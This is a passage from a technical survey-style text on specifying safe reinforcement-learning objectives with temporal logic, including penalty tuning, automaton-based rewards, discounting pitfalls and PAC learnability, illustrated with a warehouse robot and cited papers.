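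Even in a system without randomness, a delay between the point of no return and the failure can raise the penalty needed. A car speeding towards a wall, for example, may be too close to stop but not have crashed yet. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proved that a finite penalty is always enough for such systems if this delay has an upper limit. In theory, any larger penalty also works, and the best policy under it is still the best of all the safe policies. But the minimum penalty grows exponentially with the delay, because discounting shrinks later penalties.

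*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) compares the two returns directly. In its version, a robot that fails receives −C at every later step. An unsafe action leads to failure within H steps, so at best the robot earns rmax for H steps and −C from then on. A robot that stays safe earns at least rmin forever. Working through the discounted sums, safety earns more if

C > (rmax − rmin)/γᴴ − rmax.

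With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the penalty C must exceed about 0.1 if failure comes within 10 steps, 1.7 if it comes within 100, and 23,000 if it comes within 1,000.

Penalties are less suitable when the owner accepts a small risk. Suppose the warehouse owner would tolerate one entry per 10,000 trips. At p = 0.001, the robot could then take the edge route on one trip in ten and the clear route on the rest. No penalty makes this mixture the only best choice. With a penalty below 300, the robot earns most by always taking the edge route, and with one above 300, by always taking the clear route. At exactly 300, every mixture of the two earns 0.1 per step, so the reward does not favor the one the owner wants. Massiani and colleagues construct a similar example and conclude that penalties alone are a poor tool for tasks that allow some risk.

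### A weight for a whole formula

A penalty needs a moment at which to apply. The robot breaks G ¬zone at the step when it enters the zone, but there is no step at which it breaks GF charger. Shah, Voloshin and colleagues (2024), in *LTL-Constrained Policy Optimization with Cycle Experience Replay*, start instead from a reward for satisfying the formula. The robot receives 1 each time the formula's automaton reaches an accepting state, with a discount that depends on the number of earlier visits and not on the time elapsed (a scheme known as eventual discounting). If V is the expected total of these rewards and R is the expected return from the ordinary task reward, the robot maximises

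R + λV,

where the weight λ sets the importance of the formula.

Shah and colleagues prove that a large enough λ puts the formula first, provided there is a gap. Suppose the policies with the highest V beat all other policies by more than some amount ε. Then any weight above

(Rmax − Rmin) / (ε(1 − γ))

guarantees that the policy with the highest combined score also has the highest V. The proof takes the worst case. A policy with the highest V has a task return of at least Rmin/(1 − γ), and no policy can have more than Rmax/(1 − γ). By giving up the highest V, the robot can therefore gain at most (Rmax − Rmin)/(1 − γ) in task return, and it loses more than λε. Above the threshold, the loss is always greater. Among the policies with the highest V, the task reward then decides, and raising λ further doesn't change the result.

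With task rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.05, the threshold is 1/(0.05 × 0.01), or 2,000. If the gap is ten times smaller, the threshold is 20,000.

The designer usually doesn't know ε. Measuring it would require the value of V for the best policies and for the best of all the others, in an environment whose transition probabilities are hidden. Finding those values is the hardest part of the problem. The gap is certain to be positive if there are only finitely many policies, but otherwise it may be zero. In the warehouse, a policy that chooses its route at random could take the edge route on one trip in a million, or one in a billion, so its V can be arbitrarily close to the highest V without reaching it.

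When the gap is zero, a finite weight can still be enough, because the extra task reward shrinks along with the loss in V as the robot takes the edge route less often. But the theorem no longer gives a value for that weight, so Shah and colleagues treat λ as a setting to tune, for example by raising it until the robot satisfies the formula often enough.

### How a dense reward drowns a sparse one

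The theorem describes the best policy, which a learning algorithm may never find. Shah and colleagues illustrate this in FlatWorld, a simulated plane where the robot must keep visiting red, green and yellow regions while avoiding a blue one. Small purple regions scattered over the plane give a task reward of 1 per visit.

A robot that moves at random soon comes across purple regions, and the algorithm makes the actions that led there more likely. The robot receives nothing for satisfying the formula until it has visited all three coloured regions without touching the blue one. Until then V is zero in every run, so multiplying it by a larger λ has no effect. By the time the robot might have completed the sequence by luck, it has learned to stay near the purple regions and no longer explores widely.

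Shah and colleagues' method, CyclER, gives partial credit. Before training, it lists the routes through the automaton from the start to an accepting state, and from one accepting visit to the next. After each run, it checks how far the robot got along each route and bases the reward on the route that gives the most credit. On a route with three transitions, each is worth 1/3, so a robot that has visited red and then green earns 2/3 even if it never reaches yellow. Each transition counts only once between accepting visits, so the robot can't collect more credit by repeating it. In environments where the regions are hard to reach by chance, a second version of CyclER also gives credit for getting closer to the next region.

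Shah and colleagues compared CyclER with other rewards in FlatWorld and in two physics simulations, ZonesEnv and ButtonsEnv. In ZonesEnv, a wheeled or sliding "point" robot must keep visiting four coloured zones, and hazard areas give a small negative task reward. In ButtonsEnv, it must keep pressing two buttons while avoiding moving obstacles, and bonus regions give task reward. LCER, an earlier method, rewards only accepting visits but reuses each run by working out what would have happened from other automaton states. The table gives the average number of accepting visits per run, followed by the average task reward.

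| Reward for the formula | FlatWorld | ZonesEnv | ButtonsEnv |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyclER | 2.0 visits; 45.3 | 1.8 visits; −27.8 | 2.6 visits; 30.4 |
| LCER | 0 visits; 103.4 | 0 visits; −3.8 | 0 visits; 118.8 |
| LCER, trained without task reward | 0.8 visits; 30.8 | 0 visits; −2.7 | 0.6 visits; 13.2 |
| TLTL | not tested | 0 visits; −4.0 | 0 visits; 9.6 |
| BHNR | not tested | 0 visits; −0.8 | 0 visits; 35.8 |

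LCER earned more than twice as much task reward as CyclER in FlatWorld and almost four times as much in ButtonsEnv. Its task rewards varied widely, with a standard deviation of 143 in ButtonsEnv, but it never reached an accepting state. The weight λ was not obviously too small. Shah and colleagues chose the best value for each method from a range, and it was 1,000 for LCER and between 100 and 400 for CyclER.

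Removing the task reward helped LCER in two environments, so the competing reward was part of the problem. Removing it made no difference in ZonesEnv, where the formula's reward was too rare to learn from even on its own. TLTL, from Li, Vasile and Belta's paper with the office-cleaning robot, and BHNR, a related method, give more frequent feedback by scoring how close a run comes to satisfying the formula. When the task was to visit several regions repeatedly in any order, the robot could improve these scores without completing it.

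CyclER's robots still gave up task reward to meet the requirement. In FlatWorld, Shah and colleagues also trained CyclER without the task reward, and it made 2.2 accepting visits per run and scored 27.4 on that reward. When trained with the task reward, it made 2.0 visits and scored 45.3 by taking small detours through purple regions.

They then varied the weight λ in FlatWorld. At weights of 100 and 200, the robot made no accepting visits and earned 62.7 and 69.6 in task reward. At 300 it made 2.0 visits and earned 37.2, and at 400 it made 2.1 visits and earned 34.3. The results changed sharply between 200 and 300 and much less between the other neighboring values, as one would expect from the theorem, although four values in one environment aren't enough to locate the threshold precisely. The small difference between 300 and 400 may be noise, since CyclER earned 45.3 at the same weight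 of 400 in the main comparison.

### Penalties that are too heavy

Even if larger penalties never harm the best policy, an enormous one can keep the robot from learning it, as with self-driving cars early in training. Suppose the warehouse robot trains with a penalty of 400, and at first it steers so badly that it enters the zone on one trip in 50, whichever route it takes. Each trip then earns 1 but incurs an average penalty of 8, while parking earns 0. Trips become worthwhile only when the robot enters the zone less than once in 400 trips, and it can't learn to steer that well while parked.

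Braun, Auddy and Toussaint (2025), in *Trajectory First*, produced this failure in a simulated robot arm. The arm had to press a button on a box, with a penalty for hitting any other part of the box. When they raised the penalty sharply, an existing training method called Domino produced policies that avoided the box altogether and had returns near zero. Their own method first searches over complete movements and adds some that press the button to the training data. Under the same penalty, all its policies still pressed the button, although their returns fell. Pressing the button was therefore still worthwhile, but Domino had not found a safe way to do it by trial and error.

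A heavy penalty doesn't reliably make a robot leave a safety margin. In *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, Hao (2026) trained a simulated arm to reach past two pillars that it could not sense. The pillars had a radius of 3 centimetres during training and up to 5.5 centimetres in the tests. The arm received a penalty of 0.2 for every step inside a pillar, and after training it passed within 9.6 millimetres of the surface on average. Hao then trained new policies with much larger penalties and an added penalty for coming within 8 centimetres of a pillar.

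| Collision penalty | Average closest distance | Reached the goal without collision, widest pillars |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 9.6 mm | 9.5% |
| 5 | 9.9 mm | 8.8% |
| 10 | 17.3 mm | 18.0% |
| 0.2, plus the charge for closeness | 47.9 mm | 89.4% |

A collision penalty is zero whether the arm clears the pillar by a millimetre or by 10 centimetres, and a wider detour takes longer. The requirement "never touch a pillar" is also met in both cases. By that requirement, the penalty of 10 worked at the original size, cutting collisions from 6.5 to 1.0 percent of runs. But it did not protect the arm from a change that the designer had not included in training. The penalty for closeness did protect the arm from that change in all 30 training runs, though it made the path about 19 percent longer. Hao tested no collision penalty above 10, and notes that a very large one might overwhelm the reward for reaching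 the goal.

### Weights that change during training

The designer can adjust the penalty's weight as the robot learns instead of choosing it in advance. Lagrangian methods raise the weight while the robot exceeds a limit on violations and lower it when the robot is within the limit. The weight may need many updates to become large enough, and the robot keeps violating the requirement in the meantime.

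Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong (2025), in *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need*, recalculate the weights at every time step, before the robot reaches the limit. Their method, ROGER, divides a total weight of 1 between the task reward and the penalties. With a single limit on how far the robot may tilt,

penalty weight = (tilt / limit)², up to a maximum of 1,

and the task reward gets the rest. At half the permitted tilt, the penalty has a weight of 0.25 and the task reward 0.75. At the limit, the task reward has no weight at all, so the robot learns only to reduce its tilt. The tilt in the formula is an estimate from recent runs that allows for three standard deviations of variation. With several limits, the method adds up the squared ratios and gives more weight to the penalty whose limit is closer.

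ROGER was tested on a simulated Unitree B1, a 60-kilogram quadruped, which learned to walk forward while keeping its sideways and forward tilt below about 10 degrees. The comparison included a fixed penalty, tuned by testing many values, and CRPO, a method that ignores the task reward whenever a violation exceeds a set tolerance.

| Method | Violations during training | Final speed |
|---|---|---|
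| Task reward only | Estimated probability 0.85 | about 0.6 m/s |
| Tuned fixed penalty | 3 in 25,000 steps | about 0.3 m/s |
| CRPO | 0 in 25,000 steps | about 0.3 m/s |
| ROGER | 1 in 50,000 steps | 0.6 m/s |

A well-tuned fixed penalty was almost as safe as the adaptive methods, but the robot walked at half the speed it reached with ROGER. (The paper reports a 50 percent speed advantage for ROGER, but the rounded speeds differ by a factor of two.) A Lagrangian method, PDO, let the robot tilt by about 20 degrees, with an estimated violation probability of 0.02.

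A physical B1 then learned to walk from scratch in five trials of almost an hour each, without falling. It reached 0.1 metres per second after about 10 minutes and 0.3 after about 40, and its tilt stayed within the limit. In one trial it began to rock from side to side and back and forth. ROGER gave the penalties more weight, and within about five episodes the robot adjusted its gait and walked slightly slower. It also learned to walk with a shifting load and on gravel, a slippery surface and a field of steps, though on the steps it had to start from a simple trotting gait.

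These results depend on the reward and the requirement agreeing at the end of training. Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong assume that the best behaviour incurs no penalty, and a quadruped that walks well does stay nearly level. This explains how ROGER could match the speed of the robot trained on the task reward alone. The assumption fails for the warehouse robot, because its fastest route goes through the zone.

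The method also assumes that the robot's balance and its policy change gradually enough for the weights to respond in time. Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong tested this assumption on a simulated one-legged hopper, which loses its balance easily. With ROGER, the hopper travelled 20 percent farther than with the standard reward and tilted 59 percent less, but they could not guarantee that it wouldn't fall. So far, ROGER handles only limits on quantities within the robot itself, such as tilt and motor torque, and not limits on its location. It could therefore help the warehouse robot stay upright, but it couldn't help it stay out of the forbidden zone.

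## Can a reward function be made to mean the same as a logical formula?

A designer can derive a reward from the formula alone instead of adding a penalty to a task reward. Every policy that maximizes the expected return of this reward should also maximize the probability of satisfying the formula. For "eventually reach the service bay", an obvious candidate is a reward of 1 on the first arrival and 0 otherwise.

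Suppose the robot can take a route that always reaches the bay in 100 steps, or one that takes 5 steps but works only 90 percent of the time and otherwise leaves the robot stuck. The sure route has a satisfaction probability of 1 and the risky route 0.9. But with γ = 0.99, the sure route has an expected return of 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, and the risky route 0.9 × 0.99⁵, or about 0.86. The sure route has the higher expected return only when γ is above about 0.9989, so that γ⁹⁵ exceeds 0.9.

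A designer who knew these figures could choose γ = 0.999. But the threshold for γ would rise to about 0.9999 if the sure route took 1,000 steps, or if the risky route worked 99 percent of the time. In reinforcement learning, the designer usually knows neither figure, so can't tell how high γ needs to be.

### Why no discounted reward works in every environment

Alur and colleagues proved that it can be impossible to choose a reward and a discount factor below 1 that work for all transition probabilities, even if the designer knows the states, actions, labels and formula. This can happen with a formula as simple as "eventually b", even if the reward can depend on the robot's entire history.

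The proof uses four states. From the start, the robot can take a direct action or a waiting action. The direct action leads to the goal with probability p and otherwise to a dead end. The waiting action leads to a waiting room, from which the robot moves to the goal with probability q at each step.

1. Set p to 1 and q to 0. The direct action always reaches the goal and the waiting action never does, so a correct reward must give the direct action a higher return, by some margin.
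2. Lower p to just below 1 and raise q to just above 0. The waiting action is now certain to reach the goal eventually and the direct action isn't, so waiting has become the right choice.
3. If these changes are small enough, the returns hardly move. The robot almost always spends a very long time in the waiting room, just as it did when q was 0, and discounting makes whatever happens afterwards almost worthless. The direct action still has the higher return.

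With the first-arrival reward and γ = 0.99, the change in p can even be large. If q is 0.0001, the expected return is about 0.01 for waiting and about 0.5 for a direct action that works only half the time.

The proof relies on the designer fixing the reward before knowing the probabilities and on later rewards counting for less. It doesn't depend on how the reward is calculated, so memory doesn't help. A similar argument covers safety requirements such as G ¬zone.

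### Averages over the long run

If discounting causes the problem, the designer can use the long-run average reward per step instead. Alur and colleagues showed that this works for simple "eventually" and "always" requirements. They use a reward machine, whose rewards depend on its internal state. For "eventually reach the service bay", the machine gives 0 at each step until the robot first arrives and 1 at every step from then on.

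A run that reaches the bay has a long-run average reward of 1, however late it arrives, and any other run has an average of 0. The expected average therefore equals the probability of satisfying the formula, which is 1 for the sure route and 0.9 for the risky one. For G ¬zone, the machine gives a reward of 1 at each step until the robot first enters the zone and 0 from then on.

Recurring tasks such as GF charger are harder. Suppose the machine gives a reward of 1 for each visit to the charger. A robot that recharges every 1,000 steps satisfies the formula with certainty and averages 0.001 per step. Now suppose the robot can gamble once, with a 90 percent chance of recharging every 50 steps from then on and a 10 percent chance of being stranded. The gamble has a higher expected average reward, 0.018, although it is less likely to satisfy the formula. The designer could instead give 1 at every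 step for, say, 100 steps after each visit. Any cycle of up to 100 steps then averages 1, but a robot that recharges every 10,000 steps still averages only 0.01.

Alur and colleagues proved that every reward machine has this weakness if it reads only labels, such as *charger*, and not the robot's states and actions. A finite machine has finitely many simple loops, in which it passes through several internal states and returns to the first. Any loop in which *charger* holds at every step must have a higher average reward than any loop in which it never holds. Otherwise, in an environment that allowed only those two loops, maximizing reward could lead the robot to choose the wrong one. Since there are finitely many loops, there is a smallest difference in average reward between the two kinds.

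A sequence of labels can satisfy the formula by going round a charger-free loop a great many times, visiting the charger once, and repeating this pattern forever. Its average reward can't be noticeably higher than that of the charger-free loop alone. A robot that can produce this sequence with certainty will therefore earn more by gambling on constant charging, provided the gamble is nearly certain to succeed.

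The proof left open whether a machine that also reads states and actions could work. Le, Wagner and colleagues (2024) proved in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives via Optimality-Preserving Translation* that such a machine can work for every LTL formula.

They first showed that the reward needs memory. In their example, a car must visit a petrol station exactly once, and at each step it can stay at home or drive to the station and back. A car that makes one trip and then stays at home forever has the same long-run average reward as a car that never makes the trip, because both averages equal the reward for staying at home. Any memoryless reward that makes the first behaviour optimal therefore makes the second optimal too, even if the designer knows the environment completely. A reward machine avoids this by counting visits (none, one, or more than one) and gives a reward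 of 1 per step only while the count is one.

Their general method looks for circuits in the product MDP. A circuit is a set of product states with one prescribed action for each. A robot that follows these actions stays in the set and satisfies the formula. In the simpler version, the designer knows which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. The machine gives a reward of 1 for every step on a circuit, but if the robot takes any action other than the prescribed one, it gets nothing from then on. Without this rule, the robot could collect the reward while moving back and forth in a part of the circuit that doesn't include the charger.

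Le and colleagues avoid the earlier impossibility result by giving a circuit that passes the charger every 10,000 steps the same reward per step as one that passes it every 50. A machine that reads only labels cannot distinguish a very long circuit from a loop without a charger until the charger appears. Their machine can, because the designer builds it for a particular set of states and actions.

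In the full version, the designer doesn't know which transitions are possible. The machine lists every transition the robot has made, works out the circuits from this list, and updates them when the robot makes a new transition. After leaving a circuit, the robot gets no more reward until it discovers a new transition. If the robot keeps repeating the same actions, it will eventually see all their possible outcomes with probability 1, so it can't stay in a false circuit forever.

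Le and colleagues prove that no policy has an expected average reward above its satisfaction probability, and that for every policy there is another whose expected average reward is at least as high as the first policy's satisfaction probability. The highest expected average reward therefore equals the highest satisfaction probability, and a policy that comes within, say, 0.01 of the first is also within 0.01 of the second.

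The drawback is the size of the machine. With a floor of 100 cells, four actions and a four-state automaton, there are 400 × 4 × 100 = 160,000 conceivable transitions. Storing the list takes only 160,000 bits, but a learning algorithm that treats each possible list as a separate state has up to 2^160,000 states. If the designer knows which transitions are possible, the machine needs essentially no more states than the automaton. The result also guarantees learning only in the limit, with no bound on how long it takes.

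### Rewards for accepting visits

Most learning algorithms use discounted rewards, so practical methods usually come with a weaker guarantee. Their reward has an adjustable setting, such as a discount factor, and is proven to give the right policy once that setting is close enough to 1.

These methods usually start from the product of the MDP and a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton. For the cleaning robot's requirement FG clean, this automaton has a waiting state, an accepting state and a trap state. It starts in the waiting state, and the policy can make it jump to the accepting state at any time, which amounts to guessing that the office will stay clean. If the office is dirty at any later step, the automaton moves to the trap state and the run fails. The learning algorithm treats the jump as one more action, so the robot can learn from failed runs when to make it.

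Earlier methods used Rabin automata, which can have several alternative acceptance conditions, and based each reward on just one of them. *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018) gives a counterexample to this approach on a two-by-two grid. The robot starts in one corner and must settle in either of the two neighbouring cells without ever entering the opposite corner. It can rest where it is or "go", which moves it to one of the two adjacent cells at random.

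The robot is certain to succeed if it goes once and then rests. But the automaton has a separate condition for each goal, and a reward based on the first goal makes the robot leave the second and try again. If "go" picks each neighbouring cell with probability 1/2, leaving the second goal takes the robot into the forbidden corner half the time, and it succeeds with probability only 2/3. A Büchi automaton has a single condition, so the designer doesn't have to choose a goal in advance.

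The simplest reward for a Büchi automaton is 1 for each visit to an accepting state, with ordinary discounting. Voloshin, Verma and Yue (2023), in *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay*, showed how this fails. In their example, a safe action leads to an accepting visit every second step, and a risky action leads to one at every step with probability α and to a trap otherwise. The expected returns are

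safe: 1/(1 − γ²)
risky: α/(1 − γ).

The risky action earns more whenever α is greater than 1/(1 + γ). With γ = 0.99 and α = 0.6, it earns 60 and the safe action about 50, even though the risky action fails 40 percent of the time. Raising γ helped with the first-arrival reward, but here it slightly widens the range of α over which the risky action earns more, because the threshold falls towards 1/2. Voloshin and colleagues state that any α above 1/2 is enough at every γ, but their own formula doesn't quite support this. The reward and the logical formula disagree because the reward depends on how often accepting visits occur, while the formula only requires that they never stop.

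Hahn and colleagues' solution is to add an end state to the product MDP and make reaching it the robot's only objective. After each accepting transition, the run jumps to this state with a small probability 1 − ζ. The jump happens only in the training software, which draws a random number and, if the jump occurs, ends the run with a reward.

A run with k accepting transitions reaches the end state with probability 1 − ζᵏ. If the transitions never stop, this probability is 1, however many steps separate them. The method can overrate a run that has many accepting transitions and then fails. With ζ = 0.99, a run that would fail after 100 accepting transitions has a 63 percent chance of reaching the end state first.

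Hahn and colleagues prove that the policy most likely to reach the end state is also the best one for the formula if

(1 − ζ) · f < δ.

Here f is the largest expected number of accepting transitions before a run settles into its final pattern, and δ is how much more likely the best policies are to satisfy the formula than the next best. With f = 100 and δ = 0.05, ζ must be above 0.9995. Both f and δ depend on the transition probabilities, which are unknown. But if some policy is certain to satisfy the formula, any ζ between 0 and 1 works in theory, because only such policies are certain to reach the end state.

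A low ζ can still mislead a learning algorithm in that case. Hahn and colleagues tested a 41-state model in which one choice leads through many accepting transitions to eventual failure, while the other leads to success without any early accepting transitions. With low values of ζ, the algorithm rated the two choices equally good after 20,000 training runs, and choosing between them at random satisfied the formula half the time. The satisfaction probability jumped to 1 once ζ was high enough for the algorithm to rate them differently. The algorithm's estimate for the wrong choice reached the true value of 0 only at ζ = 0.9999.

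**Two discount factors.** *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues, 2019) pointed out another difficulty with the end state. Without a discount between accepting transitions, a standard algorithm such as Q-learning may settle on wrong values. For example, if it starts with an estimate of 1 for every state, nothing will lower the estimate for a trap, because the algorithm calculates each trap state's value from the value of the next trap state.

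Their method gives a reward of 1 − γB at each accepting state. The discount factor is γB at those states and γ, which is much closer to 1, everywhere else. If γ were exactly 1, a run that kept visiting accepting states forever would earn

(1 − γB)(1 + γB + γB² + …) = 1,

and a run with k visits would earn 1 − γBᵏ, as with the end state. Bozkurt and colleagues prove that as both factors approach 1, with γ approaching it much faster, the expected return approaches the satisfaction probability. Beyond some threshold, the policy with the highest return is also the best for the formula, but the threshold depends on the environment.

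Because γ is below 1, gaps between visits still lower the return. Bozkurt and colleagues used γB = 0.99 and γ = 0.99999 in their experiments. With these values, a robot that has just recharged and is certain to keep recharging every 50 steps has an expected return of about 0.95, compared with about 0.50 if it recharges every 1,000 steps. A 60 percent chance of the 50-step cycle therefore gives a higher expected return than a guaranteed 1,000-step cycle.

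The settings worked for the tasks that Bozkurt and colleagues tested. In one, a simulated robot on a 20-cell grid had to settle in a safe cell without entering an unsafe one. The shortest route from one corner carried a 20 percent risk of failure, and the robot learned to take a detour that was certain to succeed. In the other, a robot had to alternate between checking on a baby and returning to its charger, and to notify an adult if it woke the baby. The automaton for this task's formula had 47 states. After 100,000 training runs, the robot had learned a suitable route for each stage of the task.

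Voloshin and colleagues' own solution, eventual discounting, is the visit-based discount that Shah and colleagues later adopted. A run with k visits earns (1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ). Multiplying this by 1 − γ gives 1 − γᵏ, which is the probability of reaching the end state in the random-jump method when ζ = γ. The two methods therefore rank policies the same way, but eventual discounting doesn't need random jumps. It also doesn't discount between visits, so it has the same problem with values in a trap.

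Voloshin and colleagues give a bound for every γ. The satisfaction probability of the policy with the highest return is below the best possible by at most

2 · log(1/γ) · m,

where m is the largest expected number of accepting visits, over all policies, in runs that fail. With m = 10, the shortfall is at most 0.20 at γ = 0.99 and 0.02 at γ = 0.999.

In the warehouse, m can be much larger. Suppose a robot on the edge route recharges after every 10 trips and enters the forbidden zone on one trip in 1,000. On average, it recharges about 100 times before it first enters the zone. It satisfies G ¬zone ∧ GF charger with probability 0, but at γ = 0.99 its score, the return multiplied by 1 − γ, is about 0.50. That is higher than the score of a policy that satisfies the formula 40 percent of the time and otherwise fails at once. At γ = 0.9999, the robot's score falls to 0.01.

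A smaller slip probability would require a γ even closer to 1. If there are infinitely many policies, m can be infinite, and the bound guarantees nothing. In that case, as Voloshin and colleagues put it, some failing policies look like the best ones "until the heat death of the universe". With finitely many states and actions, m is finite, but the designer still doesn't know its value.

### What the designer has to know

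| Method | Reward | Must be close to 1 | What determines how close |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added end state | 1 for reaching the end state | ζ | Accepting transitions before a run settles; gap between the best and next-best policies |
| Two discount factors | 1 − γB per accepting visit | γB and γ | The same, plus the time before and between accepting visits |
| Eventual discounting | 1 per accepting visit | γ | Accepting visits in failing runs; gap between the best and next-best policies |
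| Average-reward machine | 1 per step on a known circuit | Nothing | Not applicable |

The first three methods don't contradict the theorem about discounted rewards, because their guarantees hold only when their settings suit the environment. In practice, designers choose a value that seems high enough.

Shao and Kwiatkowska (2023), in *Sample Efficient Model-free Reinforcement Learning from LTL Specifications with Optimality Guarantees*, tried to give designers explicit values. Their method generalises Bozkurt and colleagues' by letting the reward grow with the number of accepting visits so far, up to a limit U. They show that these settings are sufficient:

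U = 1/C and γ = 1 − 1/(C · N + D).

C is the expected number of accepting visits before a run fails for good. D is the expected number of non-accepting states a run visits before it settles into success, and N is the expected number of steps between accepting visits after that. In a small test environment, C and D were at most 10 and N was 1, which gives U = 0.1 and γ = 0.95. When Shao and Kwiatkowska raised U to 0.5 or lowered γ to 0.9, the algorithm didn't find the best policy. Settings closer to the theoretical limit, such as U = 0.01 or γ = 0.995, did no harm.

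They add that a designer who knows only the number of states and the smallest non-zero transition probability can divide the first by the second to get an upper bound for C and D. The result isn't always an upper bound. Suppose a robot must get through ten doors in a row, and at each door it has an equal chance of passing or going back to the start. With 11 states and a smallest probability of 1/2, the bound is 22, but the robot needs 2,046 steps on average. The expected number of steps can grow exponentially with the number of states, so a setting that is safe for every environment of a given size may be too close to 1 to be usable.

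### Building the discount into the logic

Another approach is to change the logic to match the discounted reward. *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (Littman, Topcu and colleagues, 2017) gives each temporal operator a time window of random length, which closes with a fixed probability at each step. "Eventually b" is true if b happens before the window closes, and "always b" is true if b holds until then. GLTL stands for geometric linear temporal logic, after the geometric distribution of the window's length.

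If the window closes with probability 0.01 at each step, the sure route to the service bay satisfies "eventually" with probability 0.37 and the risky route with probability 0.86. These probabilities equal the discounted returns at γ = 0.99, because a 99 percent chance of continuing at each step changes an expected value in the same way as a discount factor of 0.99. The reward and the formula now both favor the risky route, which is correct for the new task of reaching the bay before a random deadline. It is still the wrong route for an owner who doesn't mind how long the robot takes.

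With this change, the edge route's probability of satisfying an "always" requirement no longer jumps from 0 to 1 when slips become impossible. If the window closes with probability 0.01 after each trip and there is one slip in 1,000 trips, the probability is about 0.91, and it approaches 1 as slips become rarer. This also makes a GLTL formula less sensitive to small errors in estimated probabilities. However, the owner loses the guarantee that the robot will stay out of the zone forever, and has to decide how long the window should last.

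Software translates a GLTL formula into a small MDP with an accepting and a rejecting end state. The robot trains in the product of this MDP and the environment, and gets a reward of 1 for reaching the accepting state. Littman and colleagues show why the rejecting state matters with an example in which a robot must reach a goal without touching a bad state. One action passes through a bad state for a single step and then reaches the goal. The other avoids bad states and reaches the goal with probability 1 − p, but otherwise leaves the robot in a bad state forever. The second action is always better because the first never satisfies the requirement.

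Suppose instead that the designer gives 1 for the goal, deducts r for every step in a bad state, and sets γ to 0.8. With p = 0.3, the expected returns are

first action: 0.64 − 0.8r
second action: 0.448 − 1.2r.

The second action earns less for every r ≥ 0, so no penalty makes it the better choice. Raising r widens the gap because the penalty for being stuck recurs at every step. With p = 0.1, however, any r above 0.16 works. In GLTL, the task fails on first contact with a bad state, so the first action scores 0 and the second scores more than 0 for every p below 1.

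Littman and colleagues also tested a longer formula on a 25-cell grid. The robot had to reach a red cell without touching blue ones, then go to a green cell. It went around a blue wall to reach red, then straight through the wall to green, because the ban on blue ended when it reached red. The product had only 98 states, since a random window doesn't need a step counter.

### Tasks that no memoryless reward can express

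Littman and colleagues wanted a specification that would work unchanged in any environment. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, examined how far an ordinary reward, based only on the current state, action and next state, falls short of this. They defined a task as a set of acceptable policies, or a ranking of policies or of runs, rather than as a temporal logic formula. A reward expresses the task if the returns follow the same order.

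For some tasks, no reward makes the acceptable policies optimal and all others suboptimal. One is "always move in the same direction" on a grid, where the acceptable policies are always left, always right, always up and always down. In a smaller example, a robot has two states with the same two actions in each, and the acceptable policies are the two that use a different action in each state. Any reward that makes both of these policies optimal makes both actions optimal in each state, so the two policies that repeat the same action are optimal as well.

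Memory makes the grid task easy to express. A reward machine could record the robot's first move and give a reward of 1 for each later step in the same direction. The lack of memory is a different obstacle from discounting, which remains a problem even for rewards with unlimited memory when the designer doesn't know the transition probabilities.

When the designer knows the environment, an algorithm by Abel and colleagues can determine efficiently whether a suitable reward exists. It calculates the discounted number of visits to each state under every acceptable policy and every policy that differs from an acceptable one in a single action. A policy's return is the sum of these visit counts weighted by the rewards, so finding a suitable reward means solving a system of linear equations and inequalities. Standard software either finds a solution or shows that there is none.

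Abel and colleagues applied this test to random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward, and the proportion of sets with a suitable reward fell as the acceptable policies became less alike.

The answer also depends on which environment the robot will face. Abel and colleagues proved that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them, even when the environments have the same states and actions. Their algorithm can search for a common reward if the designer can list the possible environments and their transition probabilities.

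## Can a robot learn, from finitely many trials, to meet a temporal requirement?

Even if the policy that maximizes a reward is also the one that best meets the requirement, the robot still has to find that policy, or one nearly as good, in a limited number of trials. Algorithms can guarantee this with high probability for discounted rewards, but no algorithm can for most temporal requirements unless the designer knows something about the environment in advance.

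### Probably approximately correct learning

The standard guarantee is called "probably approximately correct", or PAC. The designer chooses a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ, say 0.05 and 0.1. With probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm must return a policy whose expected score is within ε of the best possible. The number of training steps may depend on ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the transition probabilities, which the designer doesn't know. The designer can therefore calculate before training how many steps are enough.

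Discounted rewards have this guarantee because they "effectively terminate", as *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2023) puts it. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the return can reach 100, but rewards after step 1,000 add less than 0.005. A one-in-a-billion transition almost never occurs within 1,000 steps, so it hardly matters if the robot never discovers it.

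Yang and colleagues turned this idea into a general condition. An objective is PAC-learnable if, for every tolerance, there is a horizon H such that any two runs with the same first H steps have scores within that tolerance. At any fixed parameter setting, discounted reward machines, GLTL, and the two-discount-factor reward of Bozkurt and colleagues all meet this condition. A robot can therefore learn a near-optimal policy for γ = 0.99999, but whether that γ is close enough to 1 for the original formula still depends on the unknown probabilities.

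### Which formulas a robot can learn

A run scores 1 if it satisfies an LTL formula and 0 if it doesn't, and a single event arbitrarily late in the run can change the score. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) proved in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* that a formula is PAC-learnable in unrestricted environments if and only if it is finitary, meaning that for some fixed number H, the first H steps of any run determine whether the run satisfies the formula.

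The requirement "stay out of the zone for 100 steps" is finitary, but G ¬zone, F service and GF charger are not. G F≤90 charger is not finitary either, even though it has a deadline, because the robot can miss a deadline at any point in an endless run. It becomes finitary if it covers only a shift of 1,000 steps.

The proof uses two environments that look the same until the robot leaves its starting state g, which rarely happens. In both, the robot has two actions in g. One moves it to the goal h with probability p per step, the other moves it to a dead end q with probability p, and otherwise it stays in g. The environments differ only in which action can lead to h. A robot that always takes that action satisfies F h with probability 1, and one that always takes the other action never satisfies it.

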